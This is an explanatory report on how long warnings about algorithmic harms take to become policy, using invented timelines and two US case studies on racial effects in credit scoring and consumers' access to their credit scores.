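# How long warnings about algorithmic harms took to reach policy, and why

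## What counts as a warning and how the delay is measured

Algorithmic harms are losses that people suffer because an automated system has ranked them, scored them or predicted something about them. A lender may turn away a borrower who would have repaid, or a police force may keep sending patrols to the neighborhood where it already has the most records. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and company employees have warned of such harms in credit scoring, crime prediction and social media. Companies and governments often took years or decades to act, and some later reversed those actions. The delay has to be measured carefully because people can disagree in good faith about which statement was the first warning and which response was the first real one.

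"Algorithm" has a wide meaning in this field. *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), published by four British regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, defines algorithmic processing as the processing of data by automated systems, including simple statistical models as well as machine learning.

A recommender system is software that ranks items for each user by predicted response, such as clicks or watch time. It bases its predictions on what that user and similar users have opened, watched or liked. The ranking determines, for instance, which posts appear at the top of a feed or which video plays next.

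A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to fall behind on a loan, based on their late payments, the amounts they owe, the age of their accounts and their recent credit applications. Lenders use it to decide whether to lend and at what price.

Predictive policing software forecasts either where crime is likely or who is likely to be involved. Place-based programs use the type, location and time of past crimes to map small areas where crime is most likely in the coming hours. Person-based programs use arrest records and similar files to list likely offenders or victims, or to score each person's risk of becoming one. Both rely on police records, which can differ a good deal from what happened.

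### Warnings and uptake

A warning is a dated statement, public or internal, that a specific algorithmic system causes or will cause a specific harm. An essay on the dangers of computers is too general to count. An engineer's memo counts even if no outsider reads it for years. An external audit, a test of a system by people who do not own it, also counts.

Uptake is a change in a company's conduct, or in law, regulation or enforcement, that responds to the warning. The change may come from the system owner (the company or agency that can alter or stop the system) or from a government acting on the owner. These need separate dates because a company can change a ranking formula in a day and reverse it the next month without telling anyone, while laws take longer to pass and tend to last. Hansen and Tickner used a narrower definition in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013),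 their study of health and environmental scares. They counted bans, restrictions and labeling requirements as regulatory action, but not companies stopping an activity for fear of liability or official decisions to study a risk further. Excluding companies would make little sense for recommender systems, where the owner is often the only party that can act quickly. Decisions to commission a study do not count as uptake here either, and neither does non-binding guidance from regulators.

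### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of the delay depends on which events count as the warning and the response. In an invented example, an analyst at a video site writes a memo in 2010 telling managers that the recommender system is steering new users toward fraudulent investment schemes. University researchers publish the same finding in 2012, and a newspaper runs the story in 2014. The company admits the problem and promises a fix in 2016. A legislature passes a law in 2017, and regulators begin to enforce it in 2019. The delay is two years if measured from the newspaper story to the company's promise, but nine if measured from the memo to enforcement.

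| Clock starts at | Promise (2016) | Law passed (2017) | Law enforced (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo (2010) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| First paper (2012) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Press story (2014) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The company's spokesman can say that it responded within two years, while a campaigner can say that people waited nine. A law professor who counts from the published research to the statute gets five. All three figures are correct, but they measure different periods. Even the two five-year intervals in the table overlap only in part.

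Estimates of delay in medical research also depend on where the measurement starts and stops. People often repeat that research evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found three estimates that agreed on 17 years but measured different points of the process. They reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and could compare few of them because the starting and stopping points varied. One of the three estimates was a sum of figures from several single studies. One of those figures was a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

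A single total also doesn't show where the time went, which had drawn little attention in the medical literature according to *How long does biomedical research take* (2015). In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the lag in any government response to an economic disturbance into the time taken to recognize the need for action, the time taken to act, and the time the action takes to have its effects. The division was useful because different policy instruments are delayed at different stages. A central bank can buy or sell securities promptly, while a change in the tax structure takes longer because officials must print new forms and taxpayers must adjust. Friedman guessed that the instruments quickest to use tend to be the slowest to take effect afterward, though he admitted that nobody had trustworthy evidence on this.

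The same division works for warnings. Recognition delay runs from the first warning to the day the system owner or a regulator acknowledges the problem. Decision delay runs from that acknowledgement to a binding decision or a product change, and effect delay runs from the decision to the date it applies in practice. In the invented case these delays are six years, one year and two years, so recognition took two-thirds of the total time. Decision delay can be short where the harm would break a law already in force, because a regulator or a plaintiff can then go to court without waiting for a legislature.

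Friedman measured delay from when the need for action arises, but this report measures it from the first warning. A system may have harmed people for years before then, and the total leaves those years out. A warning can also come before the harm. Friedman allowed that the first lag could be negative if forecasters were good enough, and a warning that a system *will* do harm is a forecast of this kind, so a company that listens to it can act before anyone gets hurt.

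This report measures the delay in each case from the earliest warning that can be dated from a surviving document, whether or not the warning was public at the time. A warning's date is the day its author wrote or published it, even if it leaked later. Where the first public warning came after an internal one, the report gives both dates, because a regulator cannot respond to a memo it has never seen. Acknowledgement means that the system's owner or a regulator states in its own name that the problem exists. A memo from an employee who has no power to change the system is therefore a warning and not an acknowledgement, and a company's agreement to look into a complaint is not an acknowledgement either.

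The decision date is the day a legislature passes a law, an agency issues a final rule or order, a court approves a settlement, or a company commits to a definite change in its product. A promise that names no definite change does not count as a decision. The effect date is the day the rule begins to apply or the changed product reaches users. Company and government actions have separate dates. Where the record gives only a year, the delay is in whole years.

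A reversal is a later decision that undoes the uptake, or the return of the same technique under another name. It has its own date and doesn't change the delay. If the legislature in the invented case repeals its law in 2022, the delay is still nine years and the protection lasted three years.

### Unanswered warnings, remembered warnings and coincidence

Some warnings have had no answer yet. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the delay is known only to be at least as long as the time so far. Dropping them makes institutions look faster than they are. Suppose companies answered three warnings after two, three and four years and have ignored a fourth for ten. The average is three years for the answered warnings, but 4.75 and still rising if the fourth is included at its minimum of ten. The median of all four is 3.5 years and will stay there however long the fourth wait turns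 out to be. The table that Morris and colleagues compiled includes a real example, from a follow-up of research projects at an Australian hospital. The upper figure for the time from ethical approval to publication is 5.7 years for quantitative studies with positive results and an infinity sign for those with negative or inconclusive results.

Any 2024 warning answered by the end of 2026 was answered in less than three years, because no more time had passed, so among recent answered cases responses will appear to have sped up even if they have not. This report therefore gives each case without uptake an open interval, counted to December 2026.

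People also remember the warnings that came true. The closest precedent for dating warnings this way is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which experts on environmental, workplace and consumer hazards dated the early warnings in their fields and traced how people used or ignored them. In every case in that volume, warnings existed and no preventive action followed. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In the second volume (2013), the editors acknowledged this gap and included a chapter on false alarms.

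In that chapter, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as regulation of a harmless thing. After checking each against the scientific literature, they accepted four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) had already criticized this count when Hansen and other colleagues first published it, arguing that the criteria let highly uncertain risks pass as "real", for example by treating a reported statistical association as a known cause. The objection has force, but even without it the count proves less than it seems to. Hansen and Tickner themselves classed only about a third of the 88 as real risks, and another third as still undecided. The cases were also drawn from critics' complaints about regulation, so they are little guide to how warnings in general turn out.

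The algorithmic cases have the same defect. They are famous partly because events or later studies confirmed many of the warnings. When a company heeded a warning before launch, no scandal followed and the warning is missing from the record, which makes the typical delay look longer than it was. Warnings that proved groundless are mostly missing too. These cases can show where the time went after somebody gave a serious warning, but not how likely the next warning is to be right or what would be lost by acting on all the wrong ones.

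A change can follow a warning by coincidence. A company may drop a feature because it was losing money, and a legislature may pass a bill that its sponsors wrote for another purpose. In the definition of uptake, a change "answers" a warning if it addresses the harm the warning described, whether or not the warning caused the change. The best evidence of causation is a decision document that cites the warning, or a settlement whose terms fix the exact fault it described. Timing alone is weak evidence, and it gets weaker as the gap between the warning and the change grows.

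### Two accounts of why policy comes late

In *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) give the mildest explanation of delay, which is that it takes time to learn what a technology does. They recall that in the early days of the railway, some people feared that the sight of a fast train would cause mental unrest, and regulators considered requiring six-foot walls along the tracks. If early warnings are usually mistaken in this way, some delay is useful. Morris and colleagues similarly accept that some lag is necessary in medicine to make sure that a treatment is safe and works.

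In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and people could still steer it, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The dilemma applies even to software, though a programmer can rewrite a formula in an afternoon. Once lenders price loans by a score, or a company's advertising income depends on a ranking, changing the code also means changing how the business works.

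Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, so that nobody has to rely on one, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from mistakes. Genus and Stirling qualify the first half of the dilemma. They argue that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may come from similar decisions, even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will behave. For example, a person who warns about a new scoring system can draw on what happened with older ones.

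According to the preface of the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, "the absence of political will" seemed to contribute to delay in its case histories even more than the lack of trusted information did. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats this passage. However, the cases were ones where the warning had proved right, and information always looks more trustworthy in hindsight. Splitting the delay at the point of acknowledgement helps a little to distinguish the causes. If ignorance is the main obstacle, most of the delay should come before acknowledgement, and if cost or unwillingness is, most should come after it. The test can mislead where an owner knows about a problem and will not admit it, so a long recognition delay that begins with an internal memo points to reluctance at least as much as to ignorance.

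In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon offered a different account, in which timing matters as much as knowledge. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it, his multiple streams framework is meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It describes three streams of activity that run side by side. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and changes of office. Policy changes when somebody joins all three during a policy window, an opening that is often brief.

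In Kingdon's account, a warning feeds only the problem stream. It can be correct, well documented and widely read and still lead to nothing, because no workable proposal exists or nobody in office wants one. Policy entrepreneurs connect the streams. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as academics and analysts. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, stresses that they need a solution ready before attention arrives, because by then it is too late to devise one. Cairney also complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's metaphor superficially. The worry is fair, because one can describe almost any law after the fact as three streams meeting. The account explains a delay only when one can name the missing proposal or the political obstacle and say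 when it changed.

Policy windows often open after a focusing event. *During Disaster* (2021) compares Kingdon's broad definition of the term, which included crises and disasters, powerful symbols, and even a policymaker's personal experience, with a later, stricter one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 to sudden, relatively rare events, and Birkland (2018) argued again that Kingdon's definition was too broad. Under the broad definition, nearly every decision has a focusing event behind it, even if it is only a legislator's own dispute with a lender. In the narrow sense, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. A mass leak of documents can therefore qualify, but a slow accumulation of studies cannot. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing dates because we can check whether a decision came within months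 of such an event or without one.

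## Credit scoring and unequal lending in the United States

The United States had a law against discriminatory lending before critics warned about credit scoring. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, and from January 1977 federal rules recognized challenges to a lending practice based on its effects, regardless of the lender's intent. A few years later, critics began to warn that statistical credit scores could reproduce discrimination. They could appeal to the law but had little evidence, because credit records leave out race. The Federal Reserve did not fill that gap until 2007, and in 2026 the federal government withdrew the rule recognizing challenges based on effects.

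### How a scorecard turns a record into points

The developer of a score begins with a sample of past loans whose outcomes are known. Traditionally the sample includes at least 1,500 defaults, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Most borrowers repay, and a model needs enough defaults to find a pattern in them. The developer derives characteristics from each record, sometimes hundreds of them, such as the number of recent late payments. Statistical procedures select the best predictors of default and give each a weight, which a scorecard expresses as points. The table shows an invented scorecard for a lender that approves anyone with 110 points or more.

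| Characteristic | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in past two years | Two or more: 10 | One: 35 | None: 60 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Over 70%: 15 | 30–70%: 30 | Under 30%: 50 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 3 years: 10 | 3–10 years: 25 | Over 10 years: 40 |

On a scorecard, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An applicant with no late payments who uses half of her credit limits and opened her first account two years ago gets 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 points, and the lender refuses her. With a 12-year-old account, she would have 130 points and get the loan. Someone with one late payment, low balances and an old account gets 125 points and also passes. A loan officer might have rejected that person at once, because officers often set separate requirements and may reject an application that fails one without considering the others.

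None of these characteristics is race, and US law forbids lenders to use race in a score. But a neutral variable can stand in for it. Suppose a city has two groups of borrowers, and 5% of group A and 10% of group B default, perhaps because people in B have smaller savings to fall back on. The lender has borrowers' ZIP codes but no data on their savings. In the North ZIP code, 90% of borrowers belong to A, and in South, 90% belong to B. The default rate is then 5.5% in North (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%) and 9.5% in South, so the model lowers the score of everyone in South. Yet A borrowers default at 5% and B borrowers at 10% in both places, so the ZIP code predicts default only because it indicates which group a person probably belongs to.

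Most real variables are harder to classify. Late payments predict default within every group, but they may be more common in some groups. A lender that counts them carries that difference into its lending decisions, though ignoring them would discard information about risk. Much of the dispute over credit scoring concerns variables of this kind.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the effects test

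The 1974 Act prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress extended it in 1976 to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B. In the version published on January 6, 1977, the Board stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to a lender's judgment of creditworthiness, as the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts. The Board took the test from employment law, where the Supreme Court had held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that a neutral job requirement can be unlawful because of its effect on a racial group. Lawyers use the term "disparate impact" for a neutral rule's disproportionate effect on a protected group, whatever the intent.

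Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and the lender's scorecard approves 700 from A and 490 from B. The disparate-impact ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher, or 49% ÷ 70% = 0.70. US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. People often apply this rule of thumb to credit, although Regulation B set no threshold. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If the lender approved 98% of A and 96% of B, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.98, well above 0.80, even though the lender refused members of B twice as often.

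The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B in 2011, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the rest of the old test. A practice with a disproportionately negative effect was still lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. In the example, the lender could defend its scorecard by showing that it predicts default. A challenger might then produce a second scorecard that leaves out ZIP codes and predicts default just as well. If it approved 690 people from A and 590 from B, a ratio of 0.86, the lender would have trouble explaining why it needed the first scorecard.

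The Act also helped to sell scoring. Large stores and finance companies had begun to use scores in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers had them. Braunstein (2010), in *Credit scoring*, testimony to Congress by the Federal Reserve's director of consumer affairs, describes one legal advantage. A lender that uses a statistically validated scoring system may count an applicant's age directly, while one that relies on its officers' judgment may consider age only where it bears on something else, such as a young applicant's short work history. A score also treats identical records identically, which makes it easier to defend than the separate judgments of a hundred loan officers. But the law was probably just an extra selling point, since scoring was already spreading before the Act and it costs little more to score a few million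 applications than a few hundred.

### Warnings without data

The Federal Reserve's *Staff paper on issues involved in the Board's request for public comment* (1979), dated July 24, concerned how to apply the antidiscrimination rules in the Board's Regulation B to credit scoring. The request was not a warning, but it shows that the regulator was considering the issue.

In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), the marketing scholar Noel Capon objected that developers used any characteristics that correlated with repayment, without explaining why they should matter, and warned that the resulting systems could disadvantage groups the law was meant to protect. According to Braunstein's later summary, the official standard for a validated system required the developer to compare creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants, pursue a legitimate business purpose, use accepted statistical methods and recheck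 the system periodically. None of these conditions required the developer to explain why a variable predicted default. A system that used the ZIP code in the invented city would meet all of them, and only the effects test could block it.

The argument intensified in the 1990s, when scoring spread to mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, encouraged its use. Scoring cut the cost of judging applications, let lenders compete far from their branches, and reduced the influence of loan officers' prejudice. Critics feared that it would shut out minority applicants with short or damaged credit records.

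In Washington, people fought over the effects test itself. In 1994, the Justice Department and several other agencies affirmed that the Act covered disparate impact. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have barred the use of disparate-impact statistics without additional evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

Neither side could show how credit scoring affected minority borrowers nationwide. Credit records include a date of birth but not race, ethnicity or sex, so researchers had done little work on the question. In the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study it.

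### The Federal Reserve's 2007 study

Board staff obtained the full credit records of more than 300,000 anonymous people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. TransUnion drew the sample in June 2003 and updated it in December 2004, so the staff could see how the same people had handled their loans in between. They combined these records with demographic information from the Social Security Administration, the first time anyone had linked the two for a large national sample. They also built their own scoring model, following industry practice as closely as possible.

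Braunstein reported to Congress that Black and Hispanic people had lower average credit scores than other racial and ethnic groups. Single people, people under 30, and residents of low-income or mostly minority neighborhoods also had lower average scores. Because identical credit records produce identical scores, the gaps had to come from differences in the records. Groups with lower scores had more payment problems, collection actions and bankruptcies. The gaps narrowed when the staff accounted for marital status, location and estimated income, but some remained. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often.

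To test for proxies, the staff re-estimated their model on samples drawn from a single group. In the example of the invented ZIP codes, A borrowers default at a rate of 5% in both places, so a model estimated on them alone would give the ZIP code no weight. It would still give weight to a record of late payments, which predicts default within the group. When the staff did this for race, ethnicity and sex, average group scores hardly changed. They concluded that the characteristics in their model were not proxies for any of the three.

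The staff did find a partial proxy for age, the length of a person's credit history. Contrary to what one might expect, when they removed the influence of age from the model, the scores of young people and recent immigrants fell slightly and those of older people rose. Recent immigrants also had slightly lower scores than their repayment justified, because their short histories resembled those of young borrowers, who repay less reliably. Dropping the length of credit history would have made the model less accurate. The alternative was to add rent and utility payments to credit records.

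Critics reply that the proxy test is too narrow. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that a developer who predicts outcomes from existing data can "bake in" earlier discrimination. If past discrimination left a family with little wealth, the family will miss a payment sooner after losing a job. The missed payment is real and predicts default within the group, so it passes the Federal Reserve's test. Counting missed payments also lowers the group's approval rate, which the effects test measures.

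In the study, Black borrowers paid somewhat higher interest on car and installment loans than white borrowers with the same scores. The staff could not fully explain the difference because credit records omit income, assets and down payments.

A lender can answer that it has to judge the risk of a loan whatever causes that risk, and that people who cannot repay gain little from borrowing. The study supports the lender on accuracy and does not contradict the critics about history. The effects test was a compromise between the two sides that let lenders use a predictive variable with unequal effects unless an equally predictive alternative did less harm.

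By 2010, bank examiners were applying a version of this test to credit scoring. Braunstein testified that they reviewed the factors in a bank's own scoring system for possible proxies and disparate impact. If a factor looked doubtful, they could examine how well it predicted default and whether another factor could replace it. When examiners had questions about a score the bank had bought from an outside firm, they told the bank to get the information from the developer.

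### Machine learning and online lenders

Online lending later raised hopes that software would eliminate loan officers' prejudice from pricing. Robert Bartlett and colleagues tested this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). They studied mortgages on which Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal insurer covered the risk of default, so differences in this risk could not justify the remaining differences in lenders' prices. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates than others of equivalent risk. The gaps at online lenders were about as large as at other lenders for some types of loan and smaller for others.

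Software can produce such gaps without using risk at all. In comments on the CFPB's 2026 rule, a consumer organization pointed out that lenders can set prices by how sensitive customers are to price. People who rarely shop around would then pay more, and they may be concentrated in one group.

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. The researchers attributed this mainly to its greater flexibility in relating ordinary variables to default, and less to its ability to infer a borrower's race. A regulator who checked such a model only for proxies for race would therefore miss most of the effect.

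More recent work suggests that unequal treatment by lenders explains less than people once thought. Neil Bhutta and colleagues, in *How much does racial bias affect mortgage lending?* (2025), found that measurable risk factors accounted for most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. Automated systems that did not use race also approved minority applicants less often. But those risk factors include credit scores, so the findings do not settle the older question about the scores themselves.

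Advocates stress the part of the gap that remains. In a National Consumer Law Center press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) states that as of 2023 lenders refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Both claims can be true, because comparing similar applicants can remove most of the gap and still leave some of it.

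### The reversal of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On November 13, 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the final rule on April 22, 2026 without changing the substance. The rule took effect on July 21.

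Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The CFPB also deleted a comment in the regulation that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test. A neutral factor is still unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a group. In the invented city, no one intended to disfavor a group, and the model took points away from South because of the default figures. The new rule would not prohibit a lender from leaving the ZIP code in for that reason alone.

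The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the law. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other listed grounds. According to the CFPB, the Federal Reserve Board relied solely on legislative history in 1977, mainly committee reports, and legislative history cannot add what the text leaves out. The agency also worried that the effects test burdened developers of AI models and pushed lenders to avoid unequal results by taking race into account, which might be unconstitutional.

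Opponents answered that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*. They also pointed to the Act's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional and so seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

A 2015 Supreme Court decision is harder for the agency to explain away. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which, like the credit law, has no wording about effects. The CFPB argues that the section differs from the credit law because a neighboring exemption for appraisers would have no purpose if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the credit law. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have read it to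 cover disparate impact and two more have assumed so without deciding, so the agency's reading is far from certain to prevail.

The two sides are closer on the practical effects. The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing their models for disparate impact, and concedes that without the test lenders may turn down some people more often or charge them more. It could not estimate how many. It expects the harm to be limited because the Fair Housing Act and state laws similar to the federal credit law still apply. Lenders that face disparate-impact claims under those laws have a reason to keep testing. But the Fair Housing Act does not cover credit cards or student loans, where one commenter noted that software makes most of the decisions. For those products, the remaining protection against unintended effects depends on the borrower's state.

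The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the Act, that the agency failed to justify it, and that the agency's acting director had no lawful authority to issue it. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, analyze lending for discrimination and report losing work as lenders respond to the rule. They have a financial interest in saying so, but their account matches the savings the agency predicted. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

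On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that they also object to two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restrict lending programs aimed at groups that have had trouble getting it.

### The delays

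| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comment to Federal Reserve study | July 1979 – August 2007 | 28 years |
| Capon's warning to Federal Reserve study | 1982 – 2007 | 25 years |
| Order from Congress to study | 2003 – 2007 | 4 years |
| Effects test published to effects test removed | January 1977 – July 2026 | 49 years, 6 months |
| Proposed removal to final rule | November 13, 2025 – April 22, 2026 | 160 days |
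| Final rule to effect | April 22 – July 21, 2026 | 90 days |

The delay in this case is measured from Capon's 1982 warning. The Board had adopted the effects test five years earlier, so the test cannot count as uptake. It was an existing legal claim, meaning a law already in force that the harm would break. In its 2007 study, the Federal Reserve acknowledged a problem for age and for recent immigrants, but rejected the charge that scores contained proxies for race. The recognition delay is therefore 25 years for the part it accepted.

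No federal rule has since restricted the contents of a credit score because of its racial effects. Examiners were checking for such effects by March 2010 at the latest, but they were following examination procedures, not a new rule or order, so their checks can't be used to date a policy decision. The federal case therefore remains open after 44 years. Later laws on the reasons for refusing credit and on access to scores addressed a different complaint.

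Much of the delay in recognizing the harm came from missing data. After Congress ordered the study, the Federal Reserve took about four years to link credit records to race, using files that a credit bureau and a government agency already held. The rule removing the effects test began to apply about 15 months after the president's order.

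## The right to see and understand a credit score

Borrowers also complained that lenders judged them by scores they could neither see nor contest. US lenders have had to give reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, but most people could not see their scores until 2001. France passed a law limiting decisions by computer in 1978, but the European Union's highest court did not apply such a limit to a credit score until 2023.

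### Reasons for a refusal

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make lenders tell applicants why they were rejected. The CFPB explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Applicants who know the reason can correct a mistake or work on a weak record, and lenders will find it harder to hide discrimination if they have to explain every refusal.

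Fortney (2010), in *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, recalls how the industry reacted when she was a lawyer for the retailer JC Penney. Score developers, including Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, argued that the only accurate reason for a refusal was the score itself. The argument had some merit, because several different improvements could each have raised an applicant's score enough to pass, so no single weakness caused the refusal. But telling applicants only that their score was too low would not help them correct an error. Neither Congress nor the Federal Reserve's staff accepted the argument, and lenders had to identify the main factors, usually up to four, that kept the applicant from passing.

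The official commentary on Regulation B describes two methods for picking them out. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the previous section's invented example, the applicant with the two-year-old account scored 100 points when she needed 110. Suppose the averages were as follows.

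| Characteristic | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 38 | 45 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 32 | 20 |

She lost the most points on the age of her account when compared with people who barely passed (22, against 12 for her balances), but on her balances when compared with all applicants (14, against 10 for account age). She can pay down a balance within months, but she can only wait for an account to age. Her notice would probably list both reasons, but on a longer scorecard, the choice of method could decide which reasons she learns about.

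The lender does not have to explain how a factor relates to its decision. An applicant might learn that she has too many credit cards without finding out how many would be acceptable.

### E-Loan and the release of scores

Fair Isaac began selling a general-purpose score in 1989, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted it for mortgages in 1995, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). In 1996 Congress gave people the right to see everything in their credit files except the scores.

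Greg Fisher, who ran a website about credit scoring, began asking the three national credit bureaus about their scores in April 1997. His chronology, *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*, includes a call to Equifax on November 7 of that year. Fisher complained that a bureau could tell people they had the wrong number of accounts, but nobody could tell them what to do about it. The employee replied that there was no right number and that the details were proprietary. Fisher's complaint is the earliest dated warning in the case. He was only one customer, but he identified a particular score and a particular harm.

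The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, heard similar complaints at a public forum in July 1999. One man preparing to buy a house had learned that his credit cards affected his score but could not find out how. The mortgage professionals he consulted seemed to know less than he did. According to the FTC's *Prepared Statement of The Federal Trade Commission on Credit Scoring* (2000), some lenders were willing to show customers their scores, but contracts with the bureaus or the score's developer prohibited it.

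On February 22, 2000, the online mortgage lender E-Loan began showing people their FICO scores for free, with an explanation of what might have lowered them. Equifax stopped supplying E-Loan with data, and TransUnion threatened to do the same. American Banker's *Equifax Pulls Plug On E-Loan After Fico Row* reports that Equifax also cut off an Iowa company that had passed data to E-Loan and refused to stop. E-Loan ended the service on April 7, after 45 days.

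Fair Isaac told the press that it did not mind people learning their scores, as long as they heard them from a lender deciding on a loan. It argued that scores change constantly and that lenders use them differently. The company also feared that people would manipulate their records if they knew too much. *Credit Scores as Important as Ever but Harder to Get* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) argued that this was unlikely to do much damage, since most people need credit for decades and might keep up the good habits.

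Fair Isaac was right that a score alone can mislead. The FTC agreed that closing an account might help one person's score and hurt another's. But secrecy also did harm. Some borrowers with fairly high scores had taken expensive subprime loans, apparently without knowing that they might qualify for cheaper ones. Developers had also changed their models after people discovered that shopping around for a loan was lowering their scores, so public knowledge could improve the scores.

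By then other companies were turning against the secrecy. Fannie Mae announced that its automated system would stop relying on the FICO score, which the company called too opaque, and Freddie Mac asked Fair Isaac and the bureaus to let borrowers see their scores. The California Senate passed a disclosure bill 32 to 1 in May 2000. The FTC endorsed disclosure on September 21, and California's governor signed the bill eight days later. The law gave Californians access to their scores from July 2001.

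Fair Isaac and Equifax started selling scores to the public on March 19, 2001, before the California law applied. Poon's history of Fair Isaac's scorecards, *What Lenders See* (2012), attributes the change to that law and the threat of a federal one. For $12.95, buyers got their score, the four main reasons for it and advice on raising it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Closing in on a key to the consumer kingdom*. In the Los Angeles Times' *For a Fee, Consumers Will Be Able to View Credit Scores Online*, a representative of Consumers Union, an advocacy group, objected that people were paying for their own information. Fair Isaac still would not let E-Loan give the scores away.

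In December 2003 the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act extended score disclosure nationwide. From December 2004, bureaus had to provide a score on request for a reasonable fee, and mortgage lenders had to give applicants the scores they used. Rules that Braunstein described to Congress in 2010 led many lenders to send borrowers free scores. Since July 21, 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, has required a lender that turns someone down partly because of a credit score to disclose the score free, along with the main factors that lowered it.

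### Guidance on complex models

Machine learning revived the developers' argument from the 1970s, since a lender may not know which of hundreds of variables led its model to refuse someone. On May 26, 2022, the CFPB (2022) told enforcement agencies in a circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their models are. In a second circular, on September 19, 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a standard form. For example, if a model marks someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would likely have to name the type of shop.

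The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency objected to guidance that adds to companies' costs, but did not criticize either circular specifically. It left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

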